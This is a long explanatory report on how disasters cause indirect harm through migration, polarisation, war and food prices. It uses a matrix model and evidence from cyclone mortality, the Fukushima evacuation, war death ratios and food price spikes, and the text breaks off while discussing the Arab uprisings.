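# Indirect effects of catastrophic risks: how mass migration, polarisation and war follow from disasters and feed one another

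## First-, second- and later-order effects of a catastrophe

The indirect effects of a catastrophe are the harms that arise from how people, markets and governments respond to it, rather than the deaths and destruction it causes directly. Mass migration, political polarisation and war are among the most serious, and each may help cause the others. An invented example shows how one effect can lead to another. Drought strikes a poor country that grows most of its own grain.

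- First-order: the harvest fails, and farming families lose their food and income.
- Second-order: grain runs short, the price of bread doubles in the cities, and poor households there eat less.
- Third-order: some of those households leave, many of them for a richer country next door.
- Fourth-order: a party in that country campaigns on a promise to expel the newcomers, and voters split bitterly over it.

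In this report, direct harm is a first-order effect, and an nth-order effect is n − 1 causal steps beyond it. The event that causes the direct harm, such as a drought, has no number because only harms are numbered.

### What the number means

Other fields number effects differently, so their labels can't be used here unchanged. In a recorded HSTalks lecture on disaster economics, the shutdown of a storm-damaged factory is a first-order loss because the lecturer starts numbering at the first indirect loss, but it is second-order under the convention above. The US National Research Council's *The Impacts of Natural Disasters* (1999) classes fire after an earthquake as a "secondary direct" loss, which would also be second-order here.

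One effect can also have several orders at once. In *The Futures Wheel*, Glenn (2021) describes a brainstorming method he invented in 1971, in which a group writes an event in the middle of a page and adds rings of consequences around it. On one such chart, which a consultant drew for the US National Security Agency, a bigger software budget is a primary, secondary and tertiary consequence, depending on which chain of events leads to it. In the invented drought, migration is a second-order effect when a farmer leaves because his own crop died, and a third-order effect when a labourer leaves because of the bread price. The order also depends on how many steps the account includes. Adding "traders hoard grain" between the failed harvest and the price rise raises the order of the price rise and everything after it by one. The order of an effect is therefore the number of links that need evidence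 within one account of events.

An effect's order does not indicate its size. Alexander and Pescaroli (2019), in *What are cascading disasters?*, put the deaths from the earthquake that struck north-east Japan in March 2011 at about 100, and those from the tsunami that followed at 19,360 or more. If the earthquake is the initial event, the second-order toll was nearly 200 times the first-order one. If the tsunami is the initial event, those deaths become first-order, which is a reason to name the starting event. Indirect harm can also be small. Cochrane (2004), in *Indirect Losses from Natural Disasters*, rejects the old rule of thumb that indirect economic loss roughly equals direct loss, because the relation varies so much from case to case. Some definitions of a cascade include severity. The one that Pescaroli and Alexander published in 2015, which Fraunhofer's *Cascading Disasters* reproduces,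 describes secondary events that tend to be at least as serious as the original. Here, a cascade is any sequence in which a disruption in one system sets off disruptions in others, large or small.

An effect's order is its place in the causal chain, which is easy to confuse with its delay because later steps usually come later. PreventionWeb, a United Nations site on disaster risk, explains direct and indirect losses as immediate and delayed ones, and a European Commission guide to the Futures Wheel recommends third-order impacts to people who want to explore the long term. But a higher-order effect can come quickly. When ash from an Icelandic volcano closed 70% of Europe's airports for almost a week in April 2010, bone marrow for transplants could not travel by air within days of the eruption. A first-order effect can also take decades, as when radiation from a nuclear blast causes a cancer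 that appears thirty years later.

The number of steps between a catastrophe and an effect matters most for how certain the effect is, though it can mislead even there. If each of three links has an 80% chance of holding, given the one before, the probability of the fourth-order effect is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. *Systemic Cascading Risks*, a 2022 post on a forum of the effective altruism movement (whose members try to work out how to do the most good), reports this decline in probability as a common objection to arguments from "n-th order effects". It replies that a society resembles a network more than a chain, so a shock can reach the same result by many routes. Two independent routes at 51% each would raise the probability to about 76%, but routes through the same society are rarely independent, and the 80% figures themselves need justification.

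The causal links in such chains often rest on little evidence. Glenn warns that a group using his Futures Wheel can come to believe it understands causes when it has found only correlations. *Exploring the Space of Possibilities in Cascading Disasters with Catastrophe Dynamics* includes a table row that links Japan's Kanto earthquake of 1923 to a broken water network, then to fires, to attacks on Koreans after false rumours, and, through political and social reforms, to World War II. The early links describe events within a short time and in one place. The last is a thesis about the causes of a world war, and evidence for the fires doesn't support it. Similarly, one study might show that droughts raise food prices and another that immigration changes votes, without anyone having shown that a drought ever changed an election.

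### Stress, trigger, crisis

Disaster researchers began studying how one hazard sets off another in the 1960s and 1970s, and found that a single earthquake could cause as many as 20,000 landslides. In the 1980s, according to Alexander and Pescaroli, Kenneth Hewitt and colleagues reversed the usual explanation of disasters. They argued that the root cause is the vulnerability of the people and places affected, and that the earthquake or flood is only the trigger. Meanwhile, complexity scientists and ecologists were working out how a lake or forest under slow pressure can suddenly change to a different state. Indirect effects were also taken up in writing on the long-term future. Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013), for example, argues that disasters matter for the direction in which they push humanity as well as for their immediate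 damage, partly because they may raise the risk of war.

In *Global polycrisis*, Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024) model how crises start, drawing mainly on complexity science and ecology. A stress is a slow pressure that builds over years or decades and weakens whatever keeps a system stable. A trigger is a fast event that tips the weakened system into crisis. They picture the system as a ball in a basin. The ball normally rolls back after everyday disturbances, but stress makes the basin shallower, so a disturbance it would once have recovered from now sends it over the rim. The crisis lasts from when the ball leaves the basin until it settles, either back in the old basin or in a new one. If it returns to the old basin and that basin is still shallow, another crisis is more likely. If it settles in a new one, the system's new state may be better or worse than the old.

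Their main illustration is the financial crisis of 2008–9. The stresses were a growing trade in opaque securities backed by overpriced housing, and banks' increasing dependence on one another's balance sheets. The trigger was the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers. The crisis ended when central banks rescued the large commercial banks, cut interest rates and injected large amounts of money into economies, after which the world economy settled into weak demand and low growth.

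The diagram shows slow-building stress multiplied by a sudden trigger, meaning that a crisis needs both. Nobody has put units on either, so the model outlines the logic but can't be used for calculation. It also fits past events rather easily, since almost any crisis follows both a worsening problem and a sudden event. The model is more informative when someone measures the stress beforehand. In the hypothetical drought, for example, it implies that the same failed harvest should drive fewer people out of a country with full granaries, which a researcher could check.

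Crises in different systems can connect in several ways. A common stress is a slow pressure that weakens two systems at once, as when an ageing population puts more demand on hospitals and also shrinks the workforce. In a domino effect, a crisis in one system triggers a crisis in another or worsens the stresses on it. For example, Lawrence and colleagues say that heavy government spending in response to Covid-19 set off inflation. In a feedback between systems, each crisis worsens the other, as when the pandemic overwhelmed hospitals, which in turn made the pandemic worse. Lawrence and colleagues adapted these categories from a comparison of thirty kinds of ecosystem shift and present them as a "grammar" for forming hypotheses. They do not estimate how strong any link is, including the links in the loops they draw between migration, nationalism and war.

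Telling the pathways apart matters in practice. Keeping migrants out might prevent a war if migration causes it, but will not if drought drives both the migration and the war.

### Polycrisis and its critics

The complexity theorists Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern coined the word "polycrisis" in the 1990s, and it became fashionable at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2023. Lawrence and colleagues define a global polycrisis as crises in several global systems that become causally entangled in ways that significantly worsen humanity's prospects. The harm the crises do together differs from, and usually exceeds, the sum of the harms they would have done separately.

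Systemic risk is the possibility that a whole system breaks down, rather than one part of it. A polycrisis is harm already under way across several systems, whereas work on systemic risk generally deals with one or two. In 2007 the banks' dependence on one another was a systemic risk. Lawrence and colleagues read 2008–9 as a polycrisis, in which the financial crash interacted with limits on oil supply and strains in food production to cause bankruptcies, higher food prices and unrest around the world. Global catastrophic risk is defined by scale. Definitions differ, but the one they cite starts at the death of 10–25% of humanity (roughly 800 million to 2 billion people today) or the collapse of civilisation. A polycrisis can fall far short of that threshold, and an asteroid strike could pass it without any interacting crises.

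Researchers disagree about what counts as a "crisis". In *Understanding polycrisis*, Mark, Holder and colleagues (2025) define it as a period of high and usually rising risk in which someone has to make critical decisions. This definition includes the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which Lawrence and colleagues exclude because it did not lead to nuclear war. Their usage works better for counting harms, since a near miss like this has no death toll, but it leaves out the moment when decisions could still help.

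Many people think the concept of a polycrisis is empty. At Davos the historian Niall Ferguson called it an "illusion", and the *Financial Times* columnist Gideon Rachman asked whether the word meant anything beyond a lot of bad things happening at once and sometimes affecting one another. Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and Janzwood replied the following month, in *Earth's polycrisis is no mere illusion*, that today's crises are more numerous and more varied than earlier ones, and that together they do far more harm than they would separately. As evidence they cited a predicted rise in the rate of global warming, from 0.18°C per decade in 1970–2010 to 0.27°C in 2010–2040, and a run of outbreaks of animal-borne disease since 2002. This evidence suggests that particular dangers are getting worse, but it does not measure the interaction between them, which is what Ferguson and Rachman doubted.

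The 2024 paper gives a better answer because it concedes that the word "polycrisis" is of little use if it covers any coincidence of troubles, and restricts it to crises that cause or reshape one another. That at least makes the claim testable. Mark and colleagues report that some critics think the links are often weak, and that the response to one crisis can ease another (the critics call these "polysolutions"). Under the 2024 definition, the combined harm of a polycrisis usually exceeds the sum of its parts. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026), a paper on Hungary's bet on electric-car batteries, borrows this definition but drops the "usually", which makes the greater harm true by definition and leaves no way to test whether crises make each other worse.

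### Migration, polarisation and war

Displacement is forced movement, within a country or across a border. Mass migration is broader and includes movement that is partly chosen; no agreed number of people makes it "mass". Forced and chosen movement are hard to separate in practice. A labourer who leaves because the price of bread has doubled has some choice, though more than a farmer whose well has run dry. The 1951 Refugee Convention uses a narrower legal category, covering people outside their own country who have a well-founded fear of persecution, so someone who crosses a border only because of drought usually does not qualify as a refugee.

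Polarisation is the division of a society into opposed camps. It is ideological when the camps move apart in their opinions, for example on taxation or immigration, and affective when they come to dislike and distrust each other. Researchers often measure affective polarisation by asking people to rate their own party and the opposing one from 0 to 100 and taking the difference. Affective polarisation can be high even when ideological polarisation is low, since people may loathe the other party while agreeing with much of its programme. Hostility to migrants is distinct from both. If every voter in the invented example had turned against the newcomers, hostility would have risen but polarisation might have fallen.

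The usual definitions of war combine a minimum death toll with a rule about who is fighting. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) records a state-based armed conflict when two parties, at least one of them the government of a state, fight over government or territory and cause at least 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year. UCDP calls the conflict a war when those deaths reach 1,000 in a year. The minimum for a war in Correlates of War, another long-running dataset, is also 1,000 battle-related deaths within twelve months. An interstate war is fought between states, and a civil war between a government and an organised group inside its own country.

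Because of these thresholds, a finding that drought makes "conflict" more likely may refer to clashes that kill thirty people. Anti-migrant riots and fighting between villages don't count as state-based conflict unless a government is one of the parties. Battle-related deaths exclude people who starve or die of disease because of a war, so a conflict can look small in both datasets even when its indirect death toll is very large.

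## How indirect harm adds up and when it exceeds direct harm

Whether a catastrophe's indirect harm exceeds its direct harm depends on how strongly each effect causes the next, and on whether later effects cause more of the earlier ones.

The simplest case is one kind of harm that causes more of itself. Suppose each unit of harm leads, one step later, to a further *a* units. One unit of direct harm then leads to a total of 1 + *a* + *a*² + ..., which equals 1/(1 − *a*) as long as *a* is below 1. If *a* is 0.5, the total is 2 and the indirect harm equals the direct harm. If *a* is 0.8, the total is 5 and the indirect harm is four times the direct harm. If *a* is 1 or more, each step does at least as much harm as the one before, so the total grows without limit.

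With several kinds of harm, a list and a table replace the single numbers. The list, written s, is the direct shock: how much harm of each kind the event itself does. The table, a matrix written A, holds the link strengths. Each entry is the amount of one kind of harm that follows, one step later, from one unit of another kind. Multiplying s by A gives the second-order harm, As. Multiplying by A again gives the third-order harm, A²s, and in general the nth-order harm is A^(n−1)s. Adding up all the orders gives:

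s + As + A²s + A³s + ... = (I − A)^(−1)s

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list it multiplies unchanged, and the exponent −1 means the matrix inverse, the counterpart of dividing. The sum is finite for every possible shock only if the spectral radius of A, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below 1. The spectral radius is the factor by which harm typically shrinks or grows from one order to the next once the chain has run for a while, so it plays the same role as a in the simple case.

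### A worked example

In this example, a flood drives people from their homes and does no other direct harm. All harm is measured in the same unit, say a thousand years of healthy life lost, and the flood causes one unit through migration. The link strengths below are invented. Estimating real ones is a separate field of research, and even using a common unit is difficult, because it is unclear how many years of healthy life are lost when voters come to loathe each other more.

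| Harm that follows one step later | From 1 unit of migration | From 1 unit of polarisation | From 1 unit of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migration | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Polarisation | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| War | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |

The flood's one unit of migration leads to 0.3 units of polarisation and 0.1 of war at second order. At third order, the 0.3 units of polarisation add 0.06 of war, and the 0.1 units of war add 0.05 of migration and 0.02 of polarisation. Later additions soon become tiny, and the totals come to about 1.09 units of migration, 0.36 of polarisation and 0.18 of war. Subtracting the flood's original unit leaves 0.64 units of indirect harm, which is less than the one unit of direct harm.

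Doubling every link raises the totals to 2.1, 1.7 and 1.1. War rises sixfold, and the indirect harm is now 3.9 times the direct shock. The increase is this large because of the loops, which all pass through war in this example. With the original links, one unit of war causes 0.05 units of further war through migration, 0.04 through polarisation, and 0.03 through migration and then polarisation, for a total of 0.12. Doubling the links multiplies the effect of the two-link loops by four and of the three-link loop by eight, so each unit of war now causes 0.6 units of further war.

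| All links multiplied by | Migration | Polarisation | War | Indirect harm as a multiple of the direct shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.6 |
| 1.28 | 1.18 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| 2.4 | 11.5 | 12.5 | 8.8 | 32 |
| 2.47 or more | no finite total | no finite total | no finite total | no finite total |

Indirect harm overtakes direct harm once the links are about 28% stronger than in the first version. At about 2.47 times the original strength the spectral radius reaches 1 and the sum no longer converges. (The formula with the inverse still produces numbers beyond that point, but they are nonsense: at 2.5 times the original links it gives minus 20 units of war.)

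This sensitivity is a serious problem for forecasting. Rough estimates of the links are good enough when the links are weak, but not near the threshold, where a 20% increase, from 2 to 2.4 times the original strength, multiplies the indirect harm by eight. An analyst who knew every link to within 20%, which would be very good for social science, could still be badly wrong about the total.

The arithmetic is also linear, so twice the shock always does twice the harm. A real country might take in 50,000 people with hardly any political effect and then split bitterly over the next 50,000, and no fixed link strength can represent such a threshold. Linearity also rules out a polycrisis as Lawrence and colleagues define it, because the formula treats the harm from two simultaneous shocks as the sum of what each would have done alone. For the joint harm to be larger, one crisis has to strengthen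 the links through which the other spreads, as when a pandemic exhausts hospitals shortly before a war fills them with wounded people.

People also adapt, so A changes over time. A government that has handled one wave of displacement may handle the next one better, or voters may have lost patience. Some responses, such as food aid, reduce harm and would enter the table as negative numbers. The series also ignores delay. It adds an effect that arrives next week to one that arrives in twenty years, so harm that grows without limit in the model might take generations to become noticeable. If the sum fails to converge, something outside the model, such as the limited number of people who can be displaced, will have to stop the growth before the harm becomes infinite.

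Studies of real disasters rarely measure A. Most measure the whole sum at once, by estimating excess deaths and comparing them with direct deaths. Researchers can do this only for events that have happened, so estimates of famine deaths after a nuclear war, for example, have to come from models. Some of the best-known measurements cover storms, a nuclear evacuation and wars. None of these involves polarisation or tests whether migration leads to war. The evacuation was itself a mass displacement, and the war studies cover deaths that follow from war, partly through displacement. The storm studies show only that indirect harm can be very large.

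### Deaths after tropical cyclones in the United States

The US government's weather agency counted an average of 24 direct deaths per tropical cyclone (a hurricane or tropical storm) that hit the contiguous United States. *Mortality caused by tropical cyclones in the United States* (Young and Hsiang, 2024) estimates that the average cyclone leads to between 7,170 and 11,430 deaths, 300 to 480 times as many.

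Young and Hsiang reconstructed the winds of 501 storms from 1930 to 2015, averaged them over each state and month, and compared them with monthly death rates from 1950 onwards. Where and when a storm lands is close to random, so each state before a storm can serve as the control for the same state afterwards. Storms come so often that a state's death rate is usually still responding to earlier ones when a new one hits, so they used deconvolution, a technique from signal processing, to separate the overlapping responses and recover the typical response to a single storm. They also allowed for temperature, the seasons, trends within each state, and national shocks such as influenza.

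Young and Hsiang find that death rates in US states hit by a cyclone stay above normal for 172 months (more than 14 years), with the effect peaking nearly six years after landfall. In any one month, the increase is about 13 deaths per affected state, too few for local doctors to notice. The total is much larger because the effect lasts so long and most storms affect several states. They calculate that cyclones contributed to 3.2–5.1% of all deaths in the contiguous United States over the period they studied.

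Several checks support the estimate. When the researchers reshuffled the storm records in four different ways, a thousand times each, the model correctly found no effect from the fake storms. The timing of infant deaths also suggests indirect causes. About 99% of the excess infant deaths came more than 21 months after the storm, so those babies had not been conceived when it struck. People aged 65 and over accounted for about 46% of all excess deaths.

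The estimate is less precise than the range of 7,170 to 11,430 makes it appear, because that range comes from different versions of the model and leaves out sampling error. For the basic estimate of deaths per unit of wind speed, the standard error is about a third of the estimate, so a conventional 95% interval would run from roughly one-third to one and two-thirds times the central figure. Even the bottom of that interval would be about 100 times the official count.

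The time window matters even more. By Young and Hsiang's figures, only about 1% of the deaths, or on the order of 100 per storm, occur in the first two months. *Short-term excess mortality following tropical cyclones in the United States*, which covers 179 cyclones between 1988 and 2019, provides a rough check because it counts deaths in the month of a storm and the month after. Its excess deaths add up to about 18,700, also around 100 per storm, in the counties and years where an excess was more than 95% likely. The comparison is loose, because that total leaves out places where deaths fell, but the two studies look compatible. The large multiple therefore comes almost entirely from deaths between the third month and the fifteenth year, when it is hardest to separate a storm's effect from everything else happening in a state.

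Nobody knows what causes these later deaths. Young and Hsiang suggest that families spend their retirement savings on repairs and then spend less on healthcare, that states cut health budgets to pay for recovery, and that stress or pollution does lasting damage. They also suggest that working-age people move away and leave older relatives without support, which would make migration one of the causes. They did not test any of these explanations. They also did not track people who left the state, but they argue that too few people move for this to explain the result. It is unclear how much life each person lost, because an excess death is any death that came earlier than it otherwise would have, whether by months or decades.

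The same wind speed led to about three times as many deaths in the states that storms hit least often as in other states, which suggests that experience weakens the links. But later storms were no less deadly than earlier ones, so the country as a whole doesn't seem to have adapted. The method has the same limit as the matrix. It assumes that the effects of separate storms add up, and does not estimate the extra harm when two strike in quick succession.

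### Evacuation and radiation at Fukushima

At Fukushima, the harm came through displacement. After an earthquake and tsunami crippled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, the Japanese government ordered everyone within 20 km to leave. It later extended the order to places where residents could expect an extra radiation dose of at least 20 millisieverts in a year. More than 150,000 people had to move.

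According to *Implications of the evacuation of hospitalized patients in a nuclear emergency*, more than 50 hospital patients died during the Fukushima evacuation or soon after it, from conditions such as kidney failure and hypothermia. Their hurried evacuation by bus had interrupted their medical care. None of these deaths involved excessive exposure to radiation. Within about a year of the accident, nearly 1,500 evacuees over 65 had died from the physical and mental stress of their new living conditions. *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher than the Radiation Risk?* puts the eventual number of deaths in the prefecture that were indirectly related to the earthquake at more than 1,700. By contrast, Japan's health ministry first attributed a death to radiation from the accident in 2018, that of a plant worker with lung cancer.

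The larger number could be too high or too low, and it is not an estimate of excess deaths. It covers deaths related to the earthquake, so it may include people whom the tsunami made homeless. "Disaster-related death" is also a legal category, which the state uses to decide who receives condolence payments. Toyoaki Sawano, a surgeon in Fukushima, explained at a *Symposium on evacuation and shelter-in-place strategies in nuclear disasters* that families have to apply, that local committees decide without uniform standards, and that some certify deaths without medical evaluation.

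The deaths caused by the evacuation should be compared with the deaths radiation would have caused if people had stayed. The actual number of radiation deaths is the wrong comparison, because it was low partly as a result of people leaving. Moving was fairly clearly the greater danger for the hospital patients. Radiation usually takes years to cause a fatal cancer, so a frail patient who depends on a drip has little to gain from avoiding one. Sawano reported that 43 patients from three hospitals died immediately after the move, and another 17 within three months. Leaving may well have been the right choice for a healthy family with small children, who were at far less risk from a bus journey.

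The matrix fits Fukushima badly because its formula assigns no indirect harm to an event that does no direct harm. The indirect harm at Fukushima came from the evacuation, which was meant to prevent direct harm, so the more radiation deaths it prevented, the higher the ratio of indirect to direct deaths.

*Categorization of disaster-related deaths in Minamisoma city after the Fukushima nuclear disaster* cites earlier findings that the victims of disaster-related deaths are mostly in their seventies and eighties, that many already needed nursing care, and that respiratory disease is the most common direct cause. Displacement was strongly linked to death for these people, but it would be a mistake to assume the link is as strong for young migrants.

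### Ratios of indirect to direct deaths in war

Researchers often estimate a war's indirect deaths by multiplying its direct deaths by a fixed ratio. The usual source is Small Arms Survey's *Global Burden of Armed Violence* (2008), a report for a diplomatic initiative called the Geneva Declaration. It compares indirect and direct deaths in 13 conflicts. The ratio was zero in Kosovo in 1998–99, 2.3 in Darfur, 9 in the Congo wars and 15.7 in Sierra Leone. In most of the conflicts it was between 3 and 15, and the median was 4.8. The report recommends a ratio of 4 as a cautious average. Applying that ratio to the roughly 52,000 direct deaths recorded per year between 2004 and 2007 gives at least 200,000 indirect deaths a year.

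The Small Arms Survey attributes the differences between wars mainly to the population's health before the war, the speed and reach of humanitarian aid, and the length and intensity of the fighting. Kosovo had decent hospitals, a short war and a quick relief effort for the people who fled. Sierra Leone was much poorer and its war lasted eleven years. Displacement contributes to much of the indirect harm, because people who flee often lose their food supply, clean water and doctor at once.

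The best-known use of the ratio comes from the Costs of War project at Brown University. *How Death Outlives War* (Savell, 2023) multiplies the 905,000–940,000 direct deaths in Afghanistan, Pakistan, Iraq, Syria, Yemen and other post-9/11 war zones by four, which gives 3.6–3.8 million indirect deaths and 4.5–4.7 million deaths in all. The range is narrow because it includes only the uncertainty about direct deaths. With ratios from 3 to 15, the same calculation gives 2.7–14 million indirect deaths.

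Savell writes that no single ratio of indirect to direct deaths can cover all conflicts, but she uses one because better data don't exist. She suspects that the true ratio is lower than 4 in Iraq and higher in Afghanistan and Yemen, though the United Nations estimate she quotes for Yemen implies only 1.5. She describes displacement, especially within a country, as making people more vulnerable to every other cause of indirect death, but the ratio can't be used to work out how many of the deaths displacement caused.

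The line between direct and indirect deaths is also partly a choice. Savell notes that the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen bombed farms, fishing boats and water facilities. If an army starves people on purpose, there is a good case for calling the deaths direct. Savell counts all non-violent deaths as indirect, whatever the intention, which raises the ratio of indirect to direct deaths without changing the total.

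### The dispute over baselines

An estimate of excess deaths needs a baseline, the death rate that people would have faced without the war. Researchers usually take the rate just before the war and assume it would have continued. Many poor countries have no reliable record of that rate. Afghanistan last attempted a census in 1979, and the Soviet invasion interrupted it. Where national figures are missing, some researchers use a regional average, which may not suit a country that was already much poorer than its neighbours.

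Estimates of indirect deaths can depend heavily on the baseline death rate, as Iraq shows. In 2013 Amy Hagopian and colleagues published a survey of 2,000 households, which put the death rate at 2.89 per 1,000 people a year before the 2003 invasion and 4.55 during the war. From the difference they estimated 405,000 excess deaths by mid-2011, with an uncertainty interval from 48,000 to 751,000. They attributed just over 60% of these to violence, which leaves roughly 160,000 indirect deaths. If the true pre-war rate were 0.5 higher, at 3.39, the excess would shrink by about 120,000. The number of violent deaths wouldn't change, so the estimate of indirect deaths would fall by about three-quarters.

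Spagat and van Weezel (2017), in *Half a million excess deaths in the Iraq war*, reanalysed the same survey and separated out non-violent deaths. In their analysis closest to the original method, the interval for non-violent excess deaths ran from minus 210,000 to plus 410,000, so the survey can't show that the war caused any indirect deaths. They also found no good evidence that non-violent deaths had risen more in the more violent provinces. That test would miss harm spread evenly across the country, such as from a cut in the national health budget. Aid to the worst-hit areas could also hide local harm.

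A wide interval around zero is weak evidence that the true number of indirect deaths was zero, and in *Estimating Indirect War Deaths Directly* (2018), Spagat and van Weezel agree that it was probably positive. Their main complaint is that researchers usually report an interval only for violent and non-violent deaths combined. Violent deaths make that total clearly positive, so readers can come away thinking that the indirect deaths are equally well established. Spagat and van Weezel also point out that child death rates usually keep falling even during wars. A baseline that assumes a constant rate would therefore miss some indirect deaths, because the rate would have fallen further without the war.

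As a result, estimates of the ratio of indirect to direct deaths can differ widely for the same war. For Iraq, the Small Arms Survey's table gives 3 for 2003–07, while Savell derives 0.5 from the Hagopian survey. For Yemen, the United Nations figure is 1.5, but the ratio is about 0.5 in an analysis of 2015–19 that attributes 67% of excess deaths to combat.

*Counting the dead in Gaza* (Khatib, McKee and Yusuf, 2024) projected that the war could eventually cause 186,000 deaths, assuming four indirect deaths for every direct one. *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) later estimated the ratio from a survey of 2,000 households, carried out around New Year 2025. Interviewers asked what had happened to everyone who had lived in each household on the day before the war began. The survey implies 75,200 violent deaths (95% interval 63,600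 to 86,800) and 16,300 non-violent deaths. The researchers would have expected 7,716 of the non-violent deaths without the war, which leaves about 8,540 indirect deaths (4,540 to 12,500), or one for every nine violent ones.

This is strong evidence against using a ratio of 4 for the first fifteen months of that war, but it doesn't settle the final toll. The 2024 projection included deaths in later months and years, and Spagat and colleagues themselves think that the ratio has probably risen since the survey, as food shortages turned into famine in Gaza City in August 2025. Interviewers couldn't reach the north or Rafah, where conditions may have been worse, and a household with no survivors could not answer. (Michael Spagat is also an author of both Iraq papers, so the sceptical case here comes largely from one researcher and his co-authors.)

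The ratio of indirect to direct deaths in Gaza is low partly because the fighting killed so many people directly. Non-violent deaths were still about twice the expected number, and more than 80% of the population had fled their homes at least once.

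## Food prices and trade as a common pathway

The indirect deaths in Iraq and Gaza occurred where the fighting was, but a disaster can also harm people thousands of kilometres away by raising food prices. Droughts, wars and blocked straits all cause part of their harm this way, as would the soot from a nuclear war.

### How a local loss becomes a world price rise

Most grain stays in the country that grows it, so a modest fall in one country's harvest can remove a large part of the world's exports. If a country grows 100 million tonnes of wheat, consumes 80 and exports 20, a drought that cuts the harvest by 10% will halve its exports if domestic consumption stays the same.

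How much a grain shortage raises prices depends on stocks. If granaries are full, their owners can sell from them until the next harvest, and the price hardly moves. If they are nearly empty, people have to eat less, and they cut back on staples only when the price rises a lot. For example, if a 10% price rise reduces consumption by 1%, a 3% shortage would raise the price by about 30%.

Governments often make this worse for one another when exporters ban sales abroad and importers cut tariffs to keep bread cheap at home. If countries that eat half the world's grain hold their own prices steady, the rest have to cut their consumption by 6% instead of 3%, and the world price rises by 60% instead of 30%. *Food prices and the multiplier effect of trade policy* (Giordani, Rocha and Ruta, 2016) describes a feedback loop in which restrictions push up the price and the higher price prompts more restrictions.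 Importers who fear further bans add to the rise by ordering more than they need.

This chain ends with poor countries that import their food. *Iran war* (2026), from the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), explains that a geopolitical crisis can make food more expensive for them in two ways, since it often raises both the dollar price of food and the value of the dollar. Households in low-income countries spend about half their income on food, so a 10% price rise costs them about 5% of their income. A government that runs out of dollars may be unable to import enough food at any price. Sri Lanka ran out of dollars in 2022, after a ban on chemical fertiliser had also damaged its rice harvest, and protesters drove out the president.

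Closing a shipping lane can raise food prices immediately if the lane carries grain, or a season later if it carries fertiliser. When fertiliser is short, farmers spread less of it, and the smaller harvest arrives months later.

### The price spikes of 2007–08 and 2010–11

The price of Thai rice roughly tripled between late 2007 and May 2008, although the world had just harvested a record crop. Only about 7% of the world's rice was traded internationally at the time. India restricted its exports, Vietnam followed, and the Philippines, then the largest importer, tried to buy huge quantities at almost any price.

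*Export Restrictions and Price Insulation during Commodity Price Booms* (Martin and Anderson, 2011) estimates that governments' attempts to shield their own consumers caused 45% of the rise in rice prices in 2006–08 and 30% of the rise in wheat prices. If so, rice prices rose about 1.8 times as much as they otherwise would have (1/(1 − 0.45)), and wheat prices about 1.4 times as much. These figures include the effects of importers' tariff cuts as well as export bans, and they depend on a model of what would have happened without either. Martin and Anderson compare these policies to a crowd standing up in a stadium to get a better view, which doesn't help if everyone does it. On average, the policies did not stabilise domestic prices, because the world price became more volatile.

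Arita and Glauber, in *Will the Iran crisis lead to another round of food price spikes?*, link the rest of the increase to droughts in Australia, low stocks, a weak dollar and an American ethanol mandate that created about 100 million tonnes of new demand for maize each year.

In 2010 the initial harvest loss was much clearer. Drought and wildfires struck Russia, which announced that it would suspend wheat exports. According to *Trade Barrier Volatility and Agricultural Price Stabilization* (2010), the announcement caused the dollar price of wheat to rise by more than half over the northern summer, and Ukraine, Kazakhstan and others then restricted their own exports. Arita and Glauber estimate that Russia's ban kept 14–15 million tonnes of wheat off the market, but note that the drought would have cut exports substantially anyway. The share of the price rise due to policy is therefore harder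 to estimate than in 2007–08. In an earlier version of their work, Giordani and colleagues estimated that a 1% increase in global export restrictions raised food prices by an average of 1.1% in 2008–10.

### Food prices and unrest

It is hard to tell whether high food prices cause unrest, because unrest can also raise prices by disrupting farming and trade, and a recession or a bad government can cause both. The best-known attempt to isolate the effect of prices is a 2015 study by the agricultural economist Marc Bellemare. He counted English-language news stories about food-related unrest around the world in each month from 1990 to 2011 and compared them with international food prices. To isolate price changes that unrest could not have caused, he used the number of natural disasters each month as an instrument, meaning something that moves prices but should affect unrest only through them.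 He found that higher prices led to more unrest but volatile prices did not.

The main weakness is the instrument, because a drought or flood can provoke unrest without changing world prices, for instance by ruining farmers or exposing an incompetent relief effort. The method would wrongly attribute some of that unrest to food prices. Journalists may also be more likely to call a protest a "food riot" when food prices are in the news. And since the outcome is a count of news stories, the size of the effect is hard to convert into a number of riots or deaths.

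In a 2015 study of major cities in Africa and Asia from 1961 to 2010, Cullen Hendrix and Stephan Haggard found that rises in world food prices were associated with more protests and riots in democracies, but not in autocracies. One explanation is that autocrats often keep food prices low in cities, at farmers' expense, because urban crowds could threaten them. Todd Smith used domestic food prices in African countries and found that a sudden increase made urban unrest more likely in the same month. Together, these studies make a fairly good case that rising food prices contribute to riots and protests.

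The evidence that rises in food prices cause civil war is much weaker than the evidence that they cause riots. Unlike a riot, a civil war needs an armed organisation that can survive for months. Samuel Bazzi and Christopher Blattman found in 2014 that swings in the prices of countries' export commodities had no detectable effect on whether new civil conflicts began. Eoin McGuirk and Marshall Burke found in 2020 that higher food prices have opposite effects in different parts of Africa, which national averages can hide. Where people grow food, higher prices reduced fighting over territory, perhaps because farming paid better than soldiering, but increased violence aimed at seizing goods. Where people grow no crops, both kinds of violence increased.

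### The dispute over bread and the Arab uprisings

World food prices were near a record when protests began in Tunisia in December 2010 and spread to Egypt, Libya, Yemen and Syria. In 2011 Marco Lagi, Karla Bertrand and Yaneer Bar-Yam argued that unrest becomes likely once the United Nations index of world food prices passes about 210, on the scale in use at the time. The index had passed that level in 2008 and again in late 2010, and a cluster of riots accompanied each peak. The three researchers had warned the US government of the danger four days before the Tunisian street vendor Mohamed Bouazizi set himself on fire, which started the protests.

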